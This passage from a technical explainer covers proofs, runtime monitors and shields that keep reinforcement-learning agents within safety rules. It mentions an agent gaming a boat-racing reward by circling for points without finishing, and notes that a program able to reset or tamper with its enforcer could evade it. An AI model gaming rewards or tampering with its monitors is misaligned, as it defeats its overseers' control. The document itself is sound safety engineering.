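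The network that the tree imitated did not have this fault, but Bastani and colleagues note that they could not tell whether it had others. A proof about the tree is useful only if the agent runs the tree, because the network can behave differently in any state that VIPER did not visit.

For larger tasks, the proofs cover less. Bastani and colleagues also trained a tree with three nodes to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. A solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps and under a linear approximation of the physics. They proved nothing about the 9,757-node tree they trained for a simulated running robot. That tree earned about 4% less reward than the network.

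VIPER's trees also take quantities such as the ball's position as input, rather than pixels. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes newer methods that use a trained network to find the objects in an image. Any proof about such a policy would assume that the network finds them correctly. The paper adds that people cannot follow the reasoning of a deep tree, even though software can list its rules. Smaller trees may be possible, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER does not achieve the best balance between size and performance.

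### Training a policy with a certificate

Training can also produce a safety certificate, which supplies the main step of the proof. The certificate is a function that marks out a set of states. No state in the set is bad, and from any state in it, the policy's action keeps the agent in the set. An agent that starts in the set therefore never reaches a bad state, by the same kind of induction that Haufe and colleagues use for games.

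Suppose the robot searches only when its charge is above 0.5 and otherwise recharges, and a search never uses more than 0.3. The set of charges of at least 0.2 is a certificate. It contains no flat battery, and no step leaves it, because a search ends with more than 0.2 and recharging only adds charge. Checking these two conditions involves at most one step at a time, so a solver can do it without following a whole run.

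With more complicated systems, a second neural network can represent the certificate. Any method can be used to find the certificate, because a bad one fails the check. The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this kind, from control tasks with two to six state variables. Each problem combines the policy, the environment model and the certificate in a single network of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Three solvers settled all 12, with an average time limit of about a minute and a half. Six of the 12 certificates were valid, which may be because the set contains certificates from before and after a final round of training.

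In another problem set, Ladner and colleagues describe a controller for a small drone that was trained together with a Lyapunov function, a certificate whose value falls at every step until the system reaches its target. The function therefore shows that the drone stays safe and settles at its target. The two best solvers proved 68 of the 80 properties and refuted the other 12, while no other solver proved any. The network has only 275 parameters, partly because another small network, trained to approximate the drone's physics, replaces the equations of motion. The proofs are about that approximation, so someone would have to bound its error before the proofs applied to a real drone.

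### Proof or enforcement?

A proof concerns the policy itself, so it remains valid if the software that blocks bad actions fails or was never installed. This matters because agents can do badly without their mask, as Huang and Ontañón's did. Blocking an action also requires a better alternative. For example, a component that overrules a collision-avoidance system has to give its own advice, which then needs a guarantee too.

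The main argument for enforcement is that it still works when the policy changes. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, object to building formal requirements into training because any change to the goals, rewards or environment means repeating the work. The same objection applies to proofs, since new weights make a different policy. A shield treats the policy as a black box, so it can stay in place when someone retrains the agent. But the shield that Anand and colleagues propose still requires information about which states can follow which, though not how likely each transition is, and it has to change if the environment does.

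The seriousness of the objection depends on the size of the system. At three seconds per problem, repeating all 186 ACAS Xu checks after retraining would take about ten minutes, so a developer could do it for every new version. For controllers of this size with a few numerical inputs, computing time is no longer a good reason to skip a proof.

For a language model that acts on a bank's behalf, enforcing a rule is easier than proving that the model will obey it. If the bank forbids transfers above £1,000 without approval, a proof would have to show that no conversation, of any length or wording, leads the model to request such a transfer. Enforcing the rule only requires checking whether each requested transfer exceeds £1,000 and, if so, whether somebody approved it.

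## Which rules can be enforced while an agent acts, and can goals?

The bank's transfer rule needs only the current request and a record of approvals. Many other rules concern the order or timing of events over a whole run, and a common notation for them is linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula is true or false of a trace. It joins statements about single steps, such as "the battery is low", using "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬), "if … then" (→) and four operators for time. Each row below uses one of these operators in a rule for the can-collecting robot:

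| Operator | Meaning | Rule | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X φ (next) | φ holds at the next step | After a low-battery warning, the robot recharges at the next step | G (warning → X recharge) |
| G φ (always) | φ holds now and at every later step | The robot never searches on a low charge | G ¬(low ∧ search) |
| F φ (eventually) | φ holds now or at some later step | The robot finds a can at some point | F can |
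| ψ U φ (until) | φ holds at some point, and ψ holds at every step before it | The robot does not search until it has permission | ¬search U permission |

Authors can nest the operators. `G F can` means that at every step the robot will still find another can later, so it keeps finding cans forever. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses `F G up` for swinging up a pendulum, which must eventually stay upright permanently.

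The "until" rule is stricter than its English wording suggests. If permission never comes, a robot that waits forever violates the formula, because φ has to hold at some point. The owner probably meant only that the robot must not search before it has permission.

### From a formula to a monitor

A runtime monitor can often check such a rule without storing the whole trace. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, gives the example of a program that may not send messages once it has read a file, so that it cannot leak what it read. In LTL the rule is G (read → X G ¬send). The monitor follows it with an automaton, a simple machine that is in one of several states and may change state with each action. This one needs two:

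| State | Program reads a file | Program sends a message | Any other action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No file read yet | move to "file read" | stay | stay |
| File read | stay | no transition | stay |

Suppose the program tries to send, read, read and send again. The monitor allows the first three actions and is then in the state "file read". That state has no transition for sending, so the monitor halts the program before it sends the second message. The monitor needs to store only one bit, however long the program runs.

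Some rules need more memory. For example, if a variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values, the stored sum can grow without limit. Schneider sees no reason to expect practical security rules to need unlimited memory.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting

For exact definitions of the safety and liveness properties described in the first section, let P be the set of traces that obey a rule, and let στ be a finite trace σ followed by a continuation τ.

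- P is a **safety property** if every trace outside P begins with some finite σ such that στ is outside P for every τ.
- P is a **liveness property** if for every finite σ there is some τ such that στ is in P.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) proposed a formal definition of liveness and showed that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The "until" rule splits into the safety property "no search comes before permission" and the liveness property "permission comes eventually". A monitor can enforce the safety property, but whether permission ever comes depends on the owner.

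Schneider's theorem concerns monitors that watch a run and can only halt it. It states that they can enforce nothing but safety properties. The argument has three steps:

1. The monitor observes one run at a time, so the rule must be one that each run obeys or violates by itself.
2. The monitor does not know what comes next, and the run may stop at any moment. If the trace so far violates the rule, the monitor has to reject it, even if a later action would have put things right.
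3. If an endless run violates the rule, the monitor has to reject it after finitely many steps, because a monitor that waits forever never halts anything.

Halting an agent can enforce a rule only if every violation is beyond repair after a finite number of steps. Rules with this property are called safety properties. The goal "eventually find a can" is not one, because the robot might always find a can at the next step, so there is never a right moment to halt it.

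The first step excludes some important rules. Whether a program leaks a secret depends on what it would have done if the secret had been different, and the trace of one run does not show that. The first step also excludes limits on a stochastic policy's probabilities, such as "search on a low charge at most 2% of the time". A monitor can count the searches in a run, but that count varies by chance and does not determine the underlying probability.

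A halting monitor also cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider considers the rule that no user may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a violation shows up in a finite log, but halting the program cannot prevent the violation because time keeps passing. If the limit is a number of execution steps instead, halting works, because a halted program takes no more steps.

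Halting may also leave things in a bad state. In another of Schneider's examples, after a customer pays, the only action the seller may take is to provide the service. The monitor can block any other action, but if the seller stops, the customer has paid without receiving the service and the monitor has no violation to report.

### Holding actions back

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker require enforcement to be sound and transparent. Soundness means that the actions that reach the outside world always obey the rule. Transparency means that a run that already obeys the rule keeps its meaning. This second requirement rules out a useless monitor that blocks forbidden messages by halting every program immediately.

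Edit automata model more capable monitors, which can suppress actions that a program attempts and insert others. Suppose a shop requires every payment to be followed by a delivery. An edit automaton can hold a payment back until the seller delivers, then release both together. If the seller never delivers, no payment goes out. A monitor that can only halt the program must decide as soon as the customer tries to pay whether to let the payment through and risk a violation, or halt and risk blocking a sale that would have followed the rule.

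Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce any reasonable "infinite renewal" property. An endless run satisfies such a property exactly when the run so far satisfies it at infinitely many points. These properties include all safety properties, some liveness properties and some that are neither. The shop rule qualifies if each sale ends before the next begins. If sales overlap so that some payment is always waiting for its delivery, the monitor may never reach a point where it can safely release everything.

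Holding an action back also requires that the agent can carry on without its result. A payment can usually wait a little, but a program that has asked to read a file generally needs the contents before it can continue. The monitor has to decide immediately whether to allow actions like the file read. It may replace a forbidden action instead of halting the run, but Schneider considers this "not materially different" from halting in terms of which rules can be enforced.

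### What every enforcer needs

These theorems assume that the enforcer controls the agent's actions and receives all the relevant ones before they take effect. In the file example, "send" has to cover every way the program could send a message, and Schneider warns that some of these may be buried deep in the system. If the definition covers email but the program can also write to a shared folder, the information can still get out even when the automaton works correctly.

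The agent must also be unable to alter the enforcer. A program that could reset the automaton to "no file read yet" could read a file and then send its contents. It could do the same by tampering with whatever passes its actions to the enforcer. Schneider and a colleague built prototypes for Intel and Java programs that insert the automaton into the program's own code. Only the inserted code can access the automaton's variables, and the program cannot skip that code.

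Finally, the enforcer must be able to tell whether the rule's terms apply, and the automaton's logic doesn't help with this. `Send` is fairly easy to recognise once someone has listed all the ways to send. `Low` depends on a battery gauge, and if the gauge reads too high, the monitor will approve a search that the rule forbids. A rule against "misleading" messages would be harder still to enforce, because no simple program can decide which messages are misleading.

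### Goals as rules

GDL states a goal as a payoff at the end of play, so anyone who has the rules and the final position can derive whether a player achieved it. Many agents have no final position. Suppose the robot also delivers parcels. What a finite log can establish then depends on how its owner words the goal:

| Rule | Formula | Can a finite log refute it? | Can a finite log confirm it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
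| Never search on a low charge | G ¬(low ∧ search) | yes | no |
| Deliver the parcel eventually | F deliver | no | yes |
| Deliver it within ten steps | deliver ∨ X deliver ∨ … (ten terms) | yes | yes |
| Keep delivering parcels forever | G F deliver | no | no |

A deadline turns the goal into a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt the robot can enforce it. But the monitor can do this by stopping the robot after nine steps. The robot then never reaches the tenth step, so it doesn't miss the deadline, but it doesn't deliver the parcel either.

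To enforce the goal usefully, the enforcer has to be able to act. *It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) constructs shields for rules with time limits. In one example, a light switch must blink at least once every three time units while it is off. The shield passes on the switch's own signals for as long as it can. If further delay would make a violation unavoidable, the shield may take a "last-chance" action and send a signal itself.

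A similar shield for the parcel would take over when the robot had just enough steps left to reach the customer. It would need a model of the environment to calculate when to take over, and a route to follow from there, so it would in effect be a second, simpler program for delivering the parcel. It might also overrule a robot that was about to deliver anyway. Bloem and colleagues allow this because, at that point, it is impossible to tell whether the system would have acted in time.

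### Goals as rewards

Developers can also train an agent on a logical goal by turning the goal into a reward. A reward machine is an automaton that follows the events of a run and gives a reward on certain transitions. For "visit the kitchen, then the office", it starts in one state, moves to a second when the robot enters the kitchen, and gives a reward of 1 when the robot then enters the office. The learner receives the machine's state along with the robot's position. A robot in the corridor needs both to choose which way to go, because its position does not show whether it has already visited the kitchen.

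The goal loses some of its meaning when the learner maximises discounted reward, which multiplies a reward by a number below 1 for each step of delay. Suppose the robot can take a short cut that delivers the parcel in two steps but loses it one time in five, or a safe route that always delivers in ten steps. The safe route is better for F deliver, because it succeeds with probability 1 instead of 0.8. But with a discount of 0.9 per step, the short cut is worth 0.8 × 0.9² ≈ 0.65 and the safe route only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so training favours the short cut.

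A discount of 0.99 reverses the order, giving about 0.78 for the short cut and 0.90 for the safe route. The order changes at a discount of about 0.972, but calculating that value requires knowing the risk and the length of each route. Yang and colleagues describe the same difficulty in several published methods that approximate LTL goals with adjustable settings. For at least two of these methods, some setting gives the best policy for the original formula, but the right setting depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which the learner does not know.

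In their main result, Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL goal can be learned with a guarantee if and only if some fixed number of steps always determines whether its formula is true. "Deliver within ten steps" meets this condition, but "deliver eventually" and "never search on a low charge" do not. The guarantee requires a learning algorithm that works in every environment with finitely many states and actions. For any margin ε and failure probability δ, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

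The reason is easiest to see with two doors. One leads to the customer and the other to a stairwell from which the robot can't return, but the robot does not know which is which. Both doors usually stick, and each attempt opens the chosen door with probability p. A robot that keeps trying the right door will eventually deliver the parcel with probability 1, and one that keeps trying the wrong door never will. Until a door opens during training, the learner can only guess. To keep the failure probability below δ, it needs at least

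N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

attempts. For δ = 0.1, that is 161 attempts if p is 1% and about 16,100 if p is 0.01%. Since the learner does not know p, it can never tell whether it has tried often enough.

With a ten-step limit, a very small p does little harm. If p is 0.1%, even the best policy delivers within ten steps only about 1% of the time, so choosing the wrong door lowers the chance of delivery by about one percentage point.

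The same example applies to the safety rule "never enter the stairwell", so a rule that a monitor can enforce may still be impossible to learn with this kind of guarantee. A monitor with a floor plan can block the wrong door at the first attempt, but a learner without one has to try the doors to find out which is wrong. Yang and colleagues tested several published algorithms on a similar model. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

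Extra knowledge about the environment can restore the guarantee. For example, given that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%, the learner can calculate how many attempts are enough. Alternatively, an algorithm can report the margin ε it has achieved, but that margin may be 1, which guarantees nothing.

### Steering a trained policy towards a goal

Anand and colleagues leave the trained policy as it is and adjust its action probabilities during the run. Their shields, called STARs, can enforce liveness goals as well as safety rules. An algorithm takes the goal and a graph of which states can follow which, and computes a "strategy template" with up to three kinds of instruction:

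- The agent must never take an **unsafe** action, so the shield sets its probability to zero.
- The agent may take a **co-live** action a few times but must eventually stop, so the shield lowers its probability each time the agent takes it.
- A **live group** is a set of actions that the agent must keep using for as long as it keeps returning to the states where they are available. The shield raises their probability each time the agent passes up the opportunity.

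For an action a in a live group, the shield replaces the policy's probability μ(a) with μ(a) + γn, where γ sets the strength of enforcement and n is the number of missed opportunities since the agent last used the group. For a co-live action, the shield uses μ(a) − γn, where n is instead the number of times the agent has taken that action. The shield then rescales the results to sum to 1, sets any probability at or below a threshold θ to zero, and rescales again.

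Suppose that at one junction the robot's policy turns towards the cans with probability 0.9 and towards the delivery point with probability 0.1. The turn towards the delivery point is in a live group, γ is 0.1 and θ is 0.05. After ten visits to the junction without that turn, the values are 0.9 and 1.1, which rescale to 0.45 and 0.55. After 170 such visits, the probability of turning towards the cans has fallen to 0.05. The threshold sets it to zero, so the robot has to head for the delivery point. With γ = 1, this happens after 17 visits.

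The threshold reconciles STARs with Schneider's theorem. A finite log can't show a violation of "eventually turn towards the delivery point", but it can show a violation of "turn there after at most 170 missed opportunities". The shield in effect enforces a stricter rule that implies the original one. It can do so because it chooses among actions instead of only halting the run.

Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy achieves the goal from every state where the template applies, if the graph is correct. The guarantee covers every possible run or holds with probability 1, depending on how they compute the template. They also prove that, under certain conditions on the graph, a small enough γ keeps the shielded policy's expected reward as close as desired to the unshielded policy's.

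They tested the method on 383 randomly generated grids with 5 to 13 cells on a side. In each 100,000-step run, a robot trained only to collect reward also had to keep returning to a set of goal cells. For comparison, they altered the same trained policy so that it tried every action now and then. At similar average rewards, the robot with the STAR visited the goal cells much more often than the altered policy did. It could reach a very high visit rate by giving up more reward, while the altered policy's rate stayed very low throughout. Raising γ reduced the reward more when the goal cells were far from the rewarding ones, because the robot spent longer travelling between them.

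The experiment shows that γ can be used to control the trade-off, but not that STARs are better than other shields. The software for the two closest methods was not accessible, so Anand and colleagues compared STARs only with their own simple alternative. They also applied a STAR to LunarLander, a standard simulation in which their trained policy landed safely but not always on the landing pad. A shield against crashes would have allowed those landings, so they used one that enforces landing on the pad.

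### Reaching a goal and pursuing it

If a log contains a delivery, the robot has met the goal "deliver eventually", but we can't tell from the log whether its policy was aimed at delivering. In the grid experiment, for example, the altered policy gives every action some probability, so in a grid where every cell can be reached from every other, the robot returns to the goal cells infinitely often with probability 1. The policy therefore satisfies the formal goal without any shield, although Anand and colleagues describe the robot as wandering aimlessly and getting there "accidentally".

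How often the robot reaches the goal cells is better evidence, but a high rate may be due to the shield. Testing whether the policy itself pursues the goal would require switching the shield off and varying the circumstances, for instance by moving the goal cells or blocking the usual route. A policy that pursues the goal should change course if its inputs show the change. The claim that a policy pursues the goal, like the claim that it obeys the rules without the shield, is about what it would do in situations that the log does not contain.

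An agent can also earn a high reward without achieving the intended goal. In 2016, OpenAI described an agent it had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race. A monitor for "finish eventually" would never have reported a violation, because the boat could always have left the lagoon and finished later. A monitor for "finish within five minutes" would have caught the failure on the first run.

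## How does a shield keep a learned agent within its rules?

Suppose the can-collecting robot works in a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. At each step it moves one cell left or right, except that if it tries to move left from cell 0, a wall keeps it there. Cell 4 is a drop, and the owner's only rule is "never in cell 4". Cell 3 is icy, so from there the robot may slide into cell 4 whatever it does, even if it turns left or locks its wheels.

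A checker that looks one step ahead would block any move that could put the robot in cell 4. In cell 2 it blocks nothing, because neither move can reach the drop. But if the robot then moves right onto the ice, the checker can no longer enforce the rule, because either move may end in the drop, and so may halting.

A shield avoids this by working out in advance from which cells the robot can obey the rule forever. The calculation starts with every cell that does not itself break the rule, then repeatedly removes cells from which no move is certain to stay in the set:

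- The starting set is {0, 1, 2, 3}.
- Every move from cell 3 may end in cell 4, so cell 3 goes. This leaves {0, 1, 2}.
- From each remaining cell, moving left keeps the robot in the set, so the calculation stops.

In general, let Post(s, a) be the set of states to which action a may lead from state s. Each round computes

Sᵢ₊₁ = {s ∈ Sᵢ : Post(s, a) ⊆ Sᵢ for some action a},

and the calculation ends when a round removes nothing. If S is the final set, the shield allows action a in state s whenever Post(s, a) ⊆ S. The robot may therefore go either way from cells 0 and 1, but only left from cell 2. Moving right from cell 2 breaks no rule by itself. The shield blocks it because nothing the robot did afterwards could rule out a violation.

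Sometimes no shield exists. If every cell were icy and could carry the robot one cell to the right, the sets would shrink to {0, 1, 2}, {0, 1}, {0} and finally the empty set. No choice of actions could then guarantee that the robot stays out of cell 4.

### The general construction

Alshiekh and colleagues generalise this calculation to any safety property that a finite automaton can track. Their running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The learner tries to save energy without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

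Alshiekh and colleagues build the shield in five steps:

1. They turn the rule into a safety automaton, which follows the run and enters an error state if the run breaks the rule. For the tank, it has to remember how recently the valve switched.
2. They describe the environment with a second automaton, the abstraction. It may leave out detail, but it must be conservative, which means that it allows everything the real environment can do.
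3. They combine the two automata into a game between the agent and the environment. At each turn the environment chooses an observation, such as a water level, and the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if the rule automaton reaches its error state while the environment is still behaving as the abstraction allows.
4. They compute the winning region W, the set of game states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. This is the same repeated removal as in the corridor.
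5. In game state g, after observation l, the shield allows every action a for which the next game state δ(g, l, a) is in W.

The tank's game has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve has to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres if nobody draws water, so opening it at 94 litres could bring the level to the limit of 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it at 3 could let the tank drain before the valve may open again. Both thresholds follow from the rule and the flow rates, although the rule states neither.

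### What the guarantees assume

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct and interfere as little as possible. A shield is correct if every trace that the learner, shield and environment can produce together obeys the rule, and the shield always leaves the learner at least one action. The proof covers any learner, provided that the run starts in the winning region, the shield receives accurate observations and the abstraction is conservative.

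A shield built exactly to the game's definition stops restricting the agent once the environment does something the abstract model rules out. Suppose cell 1 has a wet patch that the model does not include, and the robot slides from there to cell 2 while trying to go left. The model rules out this move, so the agent has now won the game, because it only has to succeed in environments that fit the model. Every later action also counts as winning, so the shield would let the robot move right from cell 2 onto the ice. A practical version should respond to such a mismatch by stopping the robot or switching to a more cautious model.

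Minimum interference means the shield blocks an action only when it has to, given the information it has. For any blocked action, Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far. In that environment, taking the action creates some chance of a violation that no later choice can remove. So no shield with the same information could safely allow the action.

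A shield can block safe moves when its model lacks information. If cell 3 is icy only in winter but the model has no seasons, the shield also blocks the move in July. It is still minimally interfering by the formal definition, which takes the shield's information as given, though the owner may find it far too strict. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) notes that errors in a shield can remove safe actions that the best policy would use. This kind of shield also blocks any step that could end in the drop, whether that happens once in a million times or half the time.

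### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses. The list is an action mask, but it comes from the winning region instead of directly from the rule. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the learner choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

The post-shield is easier to add to an existing system because it works with an already trained policy, and the learning algorithm needs no information about the shield. A pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that accepts a mask.

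During training, a post-shield raises the question of which reward to assign to a choice that the agent never carried out. Suppose the robot chooses to go right from cell 2, and the shield sends it left instead. The learner can update its estimate for "left" with the reward it received. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options for "right":

- **A penalty.** The learner finds out that the choice was bad without ever going onto the ice. However, nothing guarantees that the final policy will avoid every unsafe action.
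- **The reward for the replacement action.** Going right from cell 2 then looks exactly as good as going left, because with the shield on it has the same result. The learner has no reason to avoid it.

The shield therefore has to stay on after training in both cases.

The learner can also submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. If none is safe, the shield picks a safe action outside the ranking. A ranking keeps the executed action closer to the learner's preferences than an arbitrary replacement would, and it lets the learner update its estimates for several actions in one step.

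Some post-shields take control for longer than one action. Bloem and colleagues let their shields for timed rules choose freely after the system makes a mistake. They also add a recovery guarantee that requires the shield to return full control to the system after a finite time or, in a stricter version, within a fixed limit.

With either kind of shield, the learner in effect faces a new MDP whose states combine those of the environment and the shield. Any algorithm guaranteed to find the best policy in ordinary MDPs will therefore find the best one in this new MDP, on two conditions. The learner must observe the shield's state, such as the time since the valve last switched, unless the environment's state already determines it. If the shield has to pick a replacement action itself, it must also use probabilities that stay fixed throughout training.

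"Best" here means best with the shield on, so if all the cans in the corridor are in cell 3, the robot converges on a policy that never collects one. The argument also doesn't cover algorithms that have no convergence guarantee of their own, which include most methods for training neural networks.

### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in 2017 on small simulated tasks, mostly comparing shielded and unshielded learners:

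| Task | Rule | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | No crashes, and no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | No violations, faster learning |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid | No crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s | No violations, faster learning |
| Car driving round a block | No crashes into walls | 2 s | No crashes, faster learning |
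| Hot-water tank | Level and valve rules | under 1 s | Best policy found much sooner |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without divers | not reported | No violations, unchanged performance |

The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the tank task, the learners found the best policy with or without a shield, so the shield only sped up learning. Faster learning is plausible in tasks like these because a shielded learner wastes no steps on crashes and can learn about several actions at once.

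The form of the shield affected what the robot learned. On the 15×9 grid, only the learner that ranked three actions and received no penalties for unsafe ones found the shortest route. Those that submitted a single action or received penalties learned worse routes. On the 9×9 grid, Alshiekh and colleagues also trained a learner with large penalties and no shield, and it never reached the maximum reward.

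These experiments show that shields can work when somebody supplies a good model, and the model was exact in the grid worlds. Accurate observations were also easy to get. The Seaquest learner saw only images of the screen, but its shield got the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the game simulator. A shield for a real submarine would depend on sensors for all three.

### Why not compute the whole controller?

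Alshiekh and colleagues argue that being able to model an environment well enough to build a shield doesn't make learning unnecessary, because the shield's model has to cover only the part of the world that bears on the rule. The tank's shield needs the flow rates but not the energy consumption, which the learner has to discover. The Seaquest shield leaves out the enemies that the submarine has to avoid or destroy. The computation needed to build a shield therefore depends on the rule and the abstraction, not on everything else in the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that some model is needed if the set of safe actions depends on the state of the environment.

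The answer is convincing for the tank and Seaquest but less so for the grid worlds, where the shield's model already contained the whole layout and the opponent's movements. With that information, an ordinary planning program could probably have found the route too.

A shield can require too much computation when the safety of an action depends on many things. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, studied a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a snake must not run into itself or its opponent. The safety of a move depends on where both bodies lie, and the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the snakes' length. Könighofer and colleagues therefore compute the shield during play and only for the near future. While the snake moves along a corridor, the software estimates the risk of each choice at the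 next junction.

Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second even in the slowest of 200 measurements. In earlier work, computing a shield in advance for a similar game took about 6 hours, and that shield looked only 10 steps ahead. With a limited horizon, however, every move may turn out to be dangerous just beyond it. Two steps would be enough in the corridor, but a fast car approaching a cliff would need many more.

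### Rules that change during a run

The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues enforce a rule fixed in advance. But a robot exploring an unfamiliar building finds obstacles as it goes, and each one adds a rule against entering that cell. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) built shields for this situation in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*.

Corsi and colleagues compute one shield in advance for each cell of the map around the robot, as if that cell contained the only obstacle. During the run, they combine the shields for the cells that turn out to be blocked and allow only the actions that all of these shields allow. Preparing a shield for every combination of obstacles would require 2⁴⁰⁰ shields even for their coarsest map, which has 400 cells. If they computed a new shield from scratch each time the robot discovered an obstacle, the robot might have to wait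 for it.

Combining shields can create dead ends. Suppose someone spills paint in cell 1 of the corridor, and the owner adds the rule "never in cell 1". In cell 2, the shield for the drop allows only a move to the left, and the shield for the paint allows only a move to the right. Together they allow no move, although each shield alone always allows at least one. The software therefore has to repeat the removal procedure on the combined shield. Here it removes cell 2, which leaves only cell 0, where the robot can keep driving into the wall.

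Corsi and colleagues prove that building a combined shield from prepared shields gives the same result as computing it from scratch. Building it this way takes less work because the calculation can skip every action that a prepared shield already excludes.

A robot that is in cell 2 when the paint appears has no safe move left. To prevent this, Corsi and colleagues treat everything outside the robot's field of view as an obstacle, so the shield approves a move only if the robot can then stay safe within the area it sees. If a new shield does not cover the robot's current position, the robot keeps using the old one until a new one does. They prove that the robot always has a safe action as long as the obstacles do not move, so the proof would not cover paint that someone spills in a cell the robot has already seen to be clear.

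The method was tested on 70 random navigation tasks in simulation, and the robot never hit an obstacle. Its learned controller knew the whole map, while the shield saw only nearby obstacles. Preparing the shields took about 3 minutes with the coarsest map and 19 minutes with the finest. Each update during a run took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, while computing a new shield from scratch was up to five times slower.

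Those update times may still be too long for a real robot. The simulated robot chooses an action every tenth of a second, but each update takes several seconds, so a physical version would have to slow down considerably. The simulated robot also sometimes got stuck, which kept it within the safety rule but prevented it from completing its task. When the shield overrules the controller, it picks the allowed action closest to the proposed one. Corsi and colleagues say that choosing the best replacement for the long run is still an open problem.

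Their method divides a continuous space into cells, so it may block actions that a finer division would allow. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) instead work with continuous states and actions in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

### Tools that write the model

Pranger and Könighofer (2026) write in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that shielding has a well-developed theory but few applications in reinforcement learning. They blame the lack of convenient software and the effort of writing an environment model in a specialised language. Their Python library, tempestpy, computes a shield from a model and a rule and connects it to common training software.

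They also provide MiniGridSafe, a set of grid environments with slippery tiles and other moving agents. The software automatically writes a human-readable model for these environments. The user sets a maximum probability that an action will lead to a violation, and setting it to zero gives the strict shield described above.

Pranger and Könighofer compared training with and without shields in two of these environments and averaged the results over five runs. In one, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into the lava. Agents with shields set to risk limits of 1% and 0.1% earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

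In the other environment, an opponent patrolled the grid and the shield had a risk limit of zero. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal without getting caught, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent and its reward stayed low. The shield thus both prevented violations and supplied a skill, avoiding the opponent, that the agent failed to learn without it.

MiniGridSafe can generate an accurate model because the environment is a program that comes from the same description as the model. For any other environment, the user still has to write the model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. A mistake in either could cause the shield to allow an unsafe action. The software also has to list every state of the model, which limits it to small environments.

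An automatically computed shield can be hard to review. In the corridor, anyone can see that the shield blocks the step from cell 2 because of the ice in cell 3. But Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) find in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that in larger environments, a shield's decisions are almost as hard to interpret as the learned policy's. They generate small decision trees that explain why the shield allows some actions in a situation and blocks others.

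### What a shielded run shows about the policy

A log of a shielded run can provide evidence about how the policy behaves without the shield if it records both the proposed and the executed actions. When a post-shield guards a policy that has finished training, the run up to the first correction is what the policy would have produced by itself in the same circumstances. After a correction, the agent may be in a state that its own choice would not have led to, so the rest of the log no longer shows how the run would have gone without the shield.

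Such logs give an upper limit on how often the policy would break the rule without the shield. If the model is correct, a run that starts in the winning region can break the rule only if it includes an action that the shield would have blocked. If the shield corrected an action in 30 of 1,000 runs, the policy alone would break the rule in at most about 3% of runs of the same kind and length, allowing for sampling error. The true rate may be much lower, because a robot that steps onto the ice sometimes gets back safely. With a pre-shield, as with any action mask, the estimate requires the policy's probabilities before masking.

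*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) describes an experiment in which a learned policy stayed safe in all 100 simulated runs without a shield. Adding the shield lowered the policy's reward but provided a guarantee of safety, which the 100 runs could not provide.

Other policies depend heavily on the shield, and their results with the shield on do not reveal this. Könighofer and colleagues trained four Snake players for 270,000 steps each, with rewards that encouraged them to take risks in order to cut off the opponent. One trained without a shield and another with a shield that blocked moves with a collision risk above 1%. The other two also received a penalty of 100 for each blocked move, with the limit at 1% for one and 50% for the other. Each finished policy then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield:

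| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% limit | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with penalties, 1% limit | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with penalties, 50% limit | 741 | 925 |

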